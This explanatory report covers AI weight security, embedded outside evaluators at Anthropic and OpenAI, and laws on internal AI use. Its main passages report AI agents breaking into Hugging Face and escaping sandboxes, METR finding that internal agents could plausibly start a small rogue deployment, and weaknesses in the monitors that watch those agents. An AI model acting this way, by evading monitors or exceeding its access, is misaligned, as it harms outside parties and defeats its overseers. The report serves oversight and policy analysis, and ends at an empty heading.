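The treatment of employees matters most for AI control. Anthropic's standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic wrote this definition for people, but an AI agent that maintains the servers on which models run would be in the same position as the excluded employees. RAND's level 3 includes disgruntled employees among its attackers without this exception, so Anthropic's standard may be narrower on insiders.

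Anthropic has some defences against the attackers it leaves outside the standard, but does not claim that they are sufficient. For instance, it requires two-person approval for weight access, which applies to exactly the employees in the right-hand column. In the roadmap, it sets a goal of using AI by January 2027 to analyse records of all its critical development work for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

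The position on state attackers had changed little by August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. Its admission about its own security is credible because it has no reason to understate that security, but it is unlikely to know how secure its competitors are.

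In 2025 Anthropic justified excluding the strongest attackers by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That justification looks weaker now. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability, and it kept the model from general release. Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as the company makes its models harder to misuse through the ordinary service or to imitate by training on their outputs. New computing centres, some run by providers with weaker security, give thieves more targets.

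The roadmap describes some of the work towards stronger protection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mainly to find out how much these would reduce productivity, but had not focused on physical security of the same standard. It plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It has also added goals for the physical security of its data centres, and aims to complete a strong majority of its list of security improvements by July 2027. The list is probably more informative than the goal, but the public version of the roadmap has redactions, while staff, the board and Anthropic's oversight trust receive the full version.

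### Why outside access can weaken security

Giving outsiders access to a company's deployment systems creates new accounts, interfaces and copies of the weights that a thief might use. RAND refers to one and arguably two cases in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta and Mistral. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its weights to an early customer.

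Letting people use a model through an interface is safer than giving them its weights. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within a day of learning about it. The contractors could use the model but not copy it, and nobody took any weights. The case supports the worry about extra interfaces, but it also shows that a failure in one need not expose the weights.

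Interfaces that give deeper access to a model reveal more about it. In their classification of model access, Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its size and architecture. Fine-tuning and access to safety filters also produce knowledge that would help an attacker if it leaked.

Without inspection, however, outsiders have to take most security claims on trust. Carlucci and colleagues had to assume that their generic company used "some combination" of egress limits, approval by several people, hardware keys, segmentation and central monitoring. They treat every control that outsiders can't verify as something the company ought to disclose. Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of the ten weight controls in its August report. According to ai.rud.is, readers can't tell which six controls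 have caveats.

Outside specialists examine parts of these systems. Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, pays professional hackers to attack its systems, and says that earlier audits led to important improvements in the design of its controls. But Anthropic chooses the specialists, and the public can learn very little from a certificate about egress rates or exceptions to the approval rule. In 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses.

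An assessor can also check weight security without touching the weights, which makes the conflict less severe. The company could protect a model-sized file of random numbers the same way it protects the weights, then ask a team to try to move it out while the assessor records when an alert reaches someone. The assessor could also compare the approval records with the actual accesses and look for data channels that the egress limit doesn't count. If the assessor's notes leaked, a thief would learn where the weaknesses were but would still have to steal the weights. The notes would remain sensitive until the company fixed those weaknesses, so it would have to do so quickly.

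### Remote or supervised on-site access

When evaluators work remotely, the company often has to send credentials over the internet to a network it doesn't control. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on embedded assessments that stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. An attacker who took over an evaluator's access might be able to steal weights, remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. The danger is greatest when the evaluator can access a model's internals. An evaluator with a small security team may also be an easier target than the AI company.

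On site, assessors can work on the company's own devices, in a locked room, under escort. Other industries have long used similar arrangements. The European Central Bank's inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems from a secured office, and in American patent cases experts read source code on the owner's computers and take no copies away. An assessor with read-only access can't launch a test of the egress limit, but a member of staff could launch it while the assessor watches.

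Working on site exposes more of the company's know-how than working remotely. A person can't memorise a terabyte of model weights, but some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site assessors will learn more by accident than remote ones. In addition to contract terms, they suggest keeping assessors physically apart from unrelated work and screening what they take away.

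Remote access is cheap for ordinary questions to a model and puts the weights at little risk. Supervised work on site seems better for testing the model's internals and the systems that guard its weights, because no one could control a stolen copy, while a company can do more to limit what a visitor overhears. Charnock and colleagues leave weight security out of the first embedded assessments they recommend and list it as a later extension. Even a thorough assessment would add little to what is known about the strongest state attackers, since Anthropic concedes that it can't stop them. It could add much more about criminals, whom Anthropic says it can stop, and about Anthropic's own AI agents, which its security standard doesn't address.

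## Outside assessors inside AI companies

In 2026 a few outside evaluators began to study how AI companies use their own models internally, and some did this work in the companies' offices. The agreements for this work vary widely, and their terms often determine how much the public can learn from it.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ran internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast AI was progressing, and how staff used and monitored AI.

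METR examined whether these agents could start a rogue deployment without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

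The evidence on opportunity was probably the weakest. METR could study means and motive by running the models itself, but opportunity depends on each company's permissions and monitors, and METR had tested such systems only at Anthropic. For the other three companies, it had to rely on public documents and what the companies told it.

The terms gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required a company's approval before publication. No company could veto the public report, but companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies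 with poor results were the most likely to withdraw, the four that stayed would make the industry look safer than it is.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. Leaving them out may have been ordinary caution, but an evaluator that didn't need to be invited back might have tried harder to find out whether they were true.

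In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found previously unknown weaknesses, some of them hard to see without inside knowledge. Charnock and colleagues, in GovAI's proposal for embedded assessments, count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company's internal systems. The test gave METR its only hands-on evidence about a company's safeguards. It began because an Anthropic employee suggested it, separately from the work on the risk report.

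### Two assessments at OpenAI

In July and August 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI initially gave the researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies the allegations.

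Each investigator would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to finish all of the roughly 1,300 in six days, so AI agents did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators had plenty of computing power but too few people to check the agents' work.

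They also worked under two restrictions that extra staff would not have removed. Charnock and colleagues note that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Without the model, they couldn't rerun the episode with one condition changed, which is a standard way to check an explanation. For example, if they suspected that an unclear instruction had contributed to the attack, they couldn't clarify it and see whether the agents behaved better. Without the infrastructure data, they could see from the transcripts what the agents tried, but had to rely on OpenAI for much of what the surrounding systems had recorded.

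METR and Redwood had deeper access to OpenAI's infrastructure for a separate test of its monitoring. The test ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organization sent one researcher, and OpenAI let them consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

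OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses the evaluators found, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers can't tell whether a passage is vague because evidence was lacking or because OpenAI removed details. The summary came out on 22 October, when the system it describes was three months out of date.

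### The promises of September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators even if no competitor did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The phrase is vague because employees' access depends on their jobs. Charnock and colleagues use it more precisely to mean that an assessor should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. An assessor who studies monitoring would then see the monitors' code and records but would not be entitled to see unrelated records such as the payroll.

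Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for such access. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, points out that outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

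OpenAI soon named four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible when an attacker could use the finding, but without a deadline, a company that was slow to fix a problem could also delay its publication.

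Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, lists the work as evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That is a combined average of at least $400 million a year, a thousand times the value of the credits used in the Hugging Face investigation, so a lack of money need not limit these assessments. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled, including what information embedded evaluators should see and how they should report their findings.

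Faculty's independence is also open to question. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The letter permits such payments as long as they don't depend on the results. But Accenture makes its money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

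Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It does, however, accept free use of their models. A non-profit may struggle to carry out an investigation that needs $400,000 of computing unless the company under investigation supplies it.

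### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to keep significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October METR published its own proposal for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. A day later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access.

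Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

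Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions on narrow grounds, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what it had to remove. These are the most generous terms that any company has announced for an outside assessor, but so far they apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
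- In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.
- In the third, METR has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic described its work with Faculty in October as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's.

METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research gives a first indication of what assessors with deep access can publish. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

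Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas in October it announced only narrow grounds for redaction. METR had started the work in August, so an older agreement may explain the difference. The next few reports should show whether Anthropic redacts less of the evidence under the new terms.

Deeper access may also lead to more redaction. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the text. Two reports on different subjects can't establish this pattern, but it would be unsurprising, because the closer an assessor gets to how a company builds its models, the more of what it learns is a trade secret.

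### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Access is "based on what each evaluation needs", according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the September White House accord.

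*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the longest of the announced engagements, in which a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine training runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training. This should let it see when a bad tendency first appeared, which it couldn't learn from testing only the finished model.

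OpenAI has limited the work to agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may talk only to authorised employees selected by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

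Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the rule quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could check the monitoring records for the gap and publish the finding if it found one. If the records were missing or unclear, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

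This rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports. But a request for attestation would also tell OpenAI what somebody had told Apollo, and in a small team OpenAI might easily guess who that was.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results). METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample saved versions of the model, records of training and tests, and records from the monitors that look for misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. There is only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

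Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and can read transcripts, selected tests and safety case documents. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment.

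Transluce has editorial control over its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed dangerous behaviour in a similar model, it would tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete findings, but could not publish the result. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

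Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the table leaves it out because its work is more like a specialist supplier's than an inspector's.

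| Arrangement in 2026 | What the assessors can use | Time | Outside staff | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and four companies, February to March | Internal models, and information from the companies | Four weeks | METR's team, working with each company | A report that no company can veto, without the details that companies withhold |
| METR at Anthropic, March | Part of the agent monitoring system | Three weeks | One | Findings, after redaction |
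| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face | Transcripts and the agents' message board | Six days on site | Three | A detailed report, with limits on quoting the agents' reasoning |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Three weeks | Two | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's risk assessors can use | Ongoing | Six | Findings, after narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
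| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, training records, saved models, monitoring systems and selected staff | Four months | Six | Two reports, with an account of what limited them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Some models, alignment tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December | People whom OpenAI approves | A report on released models only |
| METR at OpenAI, agreed in November | Saved models and records from one training run | First of two planned assessments | METR's team | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |

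The three Hugging Face investigators were on site for six days, or at most 18 person-days, while Apollo's six people over four months amount to about 500. Apollo should therefore have time to read closely and follow up on surprises, which the Hugging Face investigators mostly lacked.

No assessor in the table can order a company to change anything. Each has to persuade the company in private or embarrass it in public. Transluce's dispute procedure goes further than most by letting Transluce take disagreements over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or directly to the committee. But the terms Transluce has published don't require OpenAI to adopt its recommendations or to explain why it won't.

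### Critics and OpenAI's replies

Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who in her view help assessors find their blind spots. She added that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

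OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, the company's head of frontier assurances, argued that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally.

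The reply answers the objection for an assessor who already knows whom to ask, since they can request an interview. It does little for one who doesn't know that a problem exists, because the person who could point it out may not be on anybody's list. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site reviewers things they would not put through formal channels, including concerns they haven't raised with management. OpenAI's arrangement removes much of this advantage of being on site.

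Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams, in many cases individually, and has given each organisation different terms. Approval of individuals has a precedent in nuclear inspections, where states have to consent to each international inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. In Transluce's case, OpenAI can screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The power would be more troubling if a company used it to turn away critics, and an assessor could guard against that by publishing any refusals.

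The more serious gap may be in what the four organisations have agreed to study. Thezvi welcomes the agreements and considers the assessors credible, but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Most of the new access is to models, training runs and tests. This access is valuable, and outsiders lacked much of it a year earlier. But apart from Apollo's study of internal use and METR's planned second assessment, the agreements cover little of the live systems that restrict and monitor OpenAI's agents.

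### The dismissed researchers

Before announcing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi leaves open whether that was justified.

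The researchers' own statements focus on Altman's promise to give outside assessors employee-like access. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors really get employee-level access, and called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni said outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week Balesni left the company. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate given Altman's promise, and reported that nobody had a good answer.

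These accounts don't contradict each other, since OpenAI could have had grounds to discipline staff for sharing information and could also have retreated from its promise. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules covered it. The statements about access are easier to check, and the published record supports the researchers on that point, because OpenAI's announcement and Transluce's terms both describe narrower access than an employee has.

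Whatever the reasons, the dismissals may make other employees more careful. An engineer thinking of telling Apollo about a faulty monitor now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders, and that Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. A clear written rule protecting good-faith answers to assessors' questions would remove much of that worry, and the company would give up very little by adopting it.

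### The case for continuous assessment

GovAI's proposal would replace short visits with continuous assessments. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and the alignment of the models. A company would grant any request for information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would share with the assessor. Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. Serious incidents would prompt additional investigations.

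The strongest support for keeping assessors in place continuously comes from the test of OpenAI's monitoring. The two researchers left on 11 August, OpenAI changed the system, and nobody outside the company had checked the repairs when the weaknesses became public in October. Assessors who had stayed could have rerun their tests after each change. The Hugging Face investigation also supports this, since the investigators spent part of their short visit working out how OpenAI had compiled its data and asking for a fuller set. People who already knew the company's records might have spotted the gaps sooner.

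METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to GovAI's standard. It is ongoing, METR's access resembles that of comparable employees, and METR keeps editorial control. OpenAI's agreements meet parts of the standard. Apollo's two reports in four months would satisfy the quarterly rule, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it is unfavourable. But Transluce doesn't report anything about internal-only models, even harmless details, which leaves out a whole category of findings. None of the four projects focuses mainly on agents' permissions. The proposal allows periodic reviews as a temporary substitute where continuous assessment isn't feasible yet, and Transluce's planned return in early 2027 would qualify if further visits followed.

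Continuous assessment needs many more qualified people than the field seems to have. Six assessors at each of five companies would make a permanent staff of 30, who would have to produce 20 public reports a year. Only about a handful of organisations do this work for now, and METR has a part in six of the eight arrangements in the table. GovAI's researchers warn that evaluators may have to move staff from research and pre-release testing, though they expect demand to enlarge the field over time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight.

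Long stays could also weaken an assessor's independence. METR's concern for good relations affected its judgement in a four-week pilot, and people who share an office with a company's staff for years may find it even harder to write something damaging. GovAI proposes cooling-off periods before an assessor can join a competitor, mainly to protect the company's secrets. These periods could also protect independence if they covered jobs at the assessed company. Some American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Rotating the assessors would also help, but some of the familiarity that makes continuous assessment useful would be lost.

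To ease companies' fears about their reputations, Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. This concession could undermine much of the rest of the proposal. METR's four-company pilot had a similar clause, and readers could not tell whether any company had used it. If companies insist on a right to withdraw, the assessor should at least have the right to announce that a company withdrew and at what stage.

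Companies that take part in embedded assessments accept legal and reputational risks. An assessor's notes can end up in court. In the United States, for example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as the assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid these risks by declining, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

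## What law and disclosure rules require

Several laws now require AI companies to assess the risks of using their own models internally and to report some of the results, but none of the rules in the table clearly gives an outsider the right to test the live systems that restrict and monitor a company's agents. The last column shows each rule's status in December 2026.

| Rule | Internal use | What companies report | Outside check | When it applies |
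|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered by name | A public framework, and confidential risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services | None | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered in nearly the same words | A public framework, and confidential summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services | None | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The audit clause doesn't single it out | A public framework | An independent audit of compliance | Every year |
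| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered, but the boundaries are untested | A safety framework, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market | Independent evaluators test models, and regulators can request more | Since 2 August 2025 |
| White House accord | Covers companies' internal controls | No legal duty to report | An external auditor | Signed 29 September 2026, not enforceable |

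### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

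Kwon and Casper point out, however, that the act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company therefore has to publish a transparency report on a new model only when it releases the model outside the company. By then, its own agents may have been running on that model for months.

State officials should learn about internal use sooner. The California Legislature's digest of SB 53 says a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers usually do this every three months, but they can follow another written schedule, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later. GovBuddy's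 *SB 53* explains that developers submit the summaries of internal risk confidentially, so the public doesn't see them.

A company must also review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" internally. The act doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company relies on its work. A company that runs 1,000 agents on a new model for a fortnight could plausibly call that a trial rather than extensive use.

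The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries without the test data behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the act for checking whether the summaries are accurate. The act forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists civil penalties for violations. But a developer can be penalized for a false statement only if someone discovers that it is false.

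Employees are the people most likely to discover a problem with a company's deployment systems. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who raised the concern. The legal protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains servers and notices that some agents' logs are missing might not be protected.

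Companies also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, and to say whether internal use was involved. The definition of these incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company therefore may not have to tell the state about its agents breaking out of a sandbox, even if they do so many times, as agents did in 2026.

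New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law, and it also leaves "extensively" undefined. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers. It also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California has no register, so its officials have to work out which companies the law covers. Even New York's register doesn't show which models companies run internally. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

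Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", according to a clause quoted in Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. The audit covers the section of the law that makes developers publish a framework, which must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. How closely an auditor examines internal agents may therefore depend on what the company's framework promises. An auditor can test a promise to catch 90% of simulated attacks, but a company that promises "appropriate monitoring" could pass by producing a policy document.

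### When duties begin at market release

Product regulation usually assumes that a product puts the public at risk only once it is sold, after development and testing. An internal research agent can do damage before the company has anything to sell. Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicines, where American regulators see trial protocols before testing starts.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request, which is more than any of the state laws offer. But the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to a model used only inside the company. The department would also have to know that a model exists before it could request it.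 Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because officials need facts about a model's training and use to establish jurisdiction, but can't demand those facts until they have jurisdiction.

The EU AI Act is harder to interpret. Its obligations for general-purpose models refer to models "placed on the market", which appears to exclude a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper set out the argument that the act reaches internal use anyway:

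1. The act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, and its definition of that term includes supply "for own use".
2. A company that gives a model tools, permissions and connections to its infrastructure has built an AI system around it.
3. Under Recital 97, which helps explain how to read the act, a model should count as placed on the market once its provider integrates it into a system and puts that system into service.
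4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to most models that companies use as internal agents.

The act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this exemption as covering a model that researchers deliberately made deceptive to study deception, but not an agent that speeds up work on a commercial model. Another exemption covers research and testing only until the company puts the system into service.

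The best argument against this interpretation also comes from Recital 97, which says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. An AI company might say that its coding agents fit this description. That would be hard to defend at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, because that code presumably includes the software behind its products. It would be easier to defend for a prototype that only a few researchers use, such as the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A court could rule either way, but the interpretation that includes internal agents seems stronger for agents that do everyday engineering.

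Even if the act covers a model, the regulator may learn little about how the company uses it. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must manage risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even for a model they never release, but they must submit a detailed model report only when they place a model on the market. For a model that a company treats as purely internal, the regulator would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

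A model that customers also use gets a fuller report. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on disclosure that this report must describe the model's use in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. The company must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has access to more tools. Giving research agents a new permission might therefore require an update, but the company decides whether the change is material.

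The code also requires independent external evaluators to test models, and the act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. Because these powers concern the model, an assessor who wanted to send a test alert through a company's monitoring system would have to argue that the model can't be evaluated properly without that test. This argument is also untested.

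One reason to start duties at release is that release is a public event with a date, while a model can move from experiment to everyday use without anyone deciding that it should. Another is the burden on research. If duties started with the first internal use, a researcher might have to complete a risk assessment before trying an unfinished model for an afternoon. Kwon and Casper warn that poorly designed rules could burden legitimate research.

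Charnock and colleagues suggest a definition that avoids much of this difficulty. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks, such as generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. A law with this definition would cover an agent that edits the training code for the next model, but not the researcher's afternoon experiment.

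### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In principle, it applies to internal agents more directly than laws written around product releases do, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

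An audit's value depends on what the auditors are allowed to examine. Companies can keep a promise to hire an auditor while granting very different levels of access, as METR's work at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI show. A public promise may still have some legal force, because a state can sue a company for misleading the public about its practices, as California has now done.

### Checking a claim that agents are monitored

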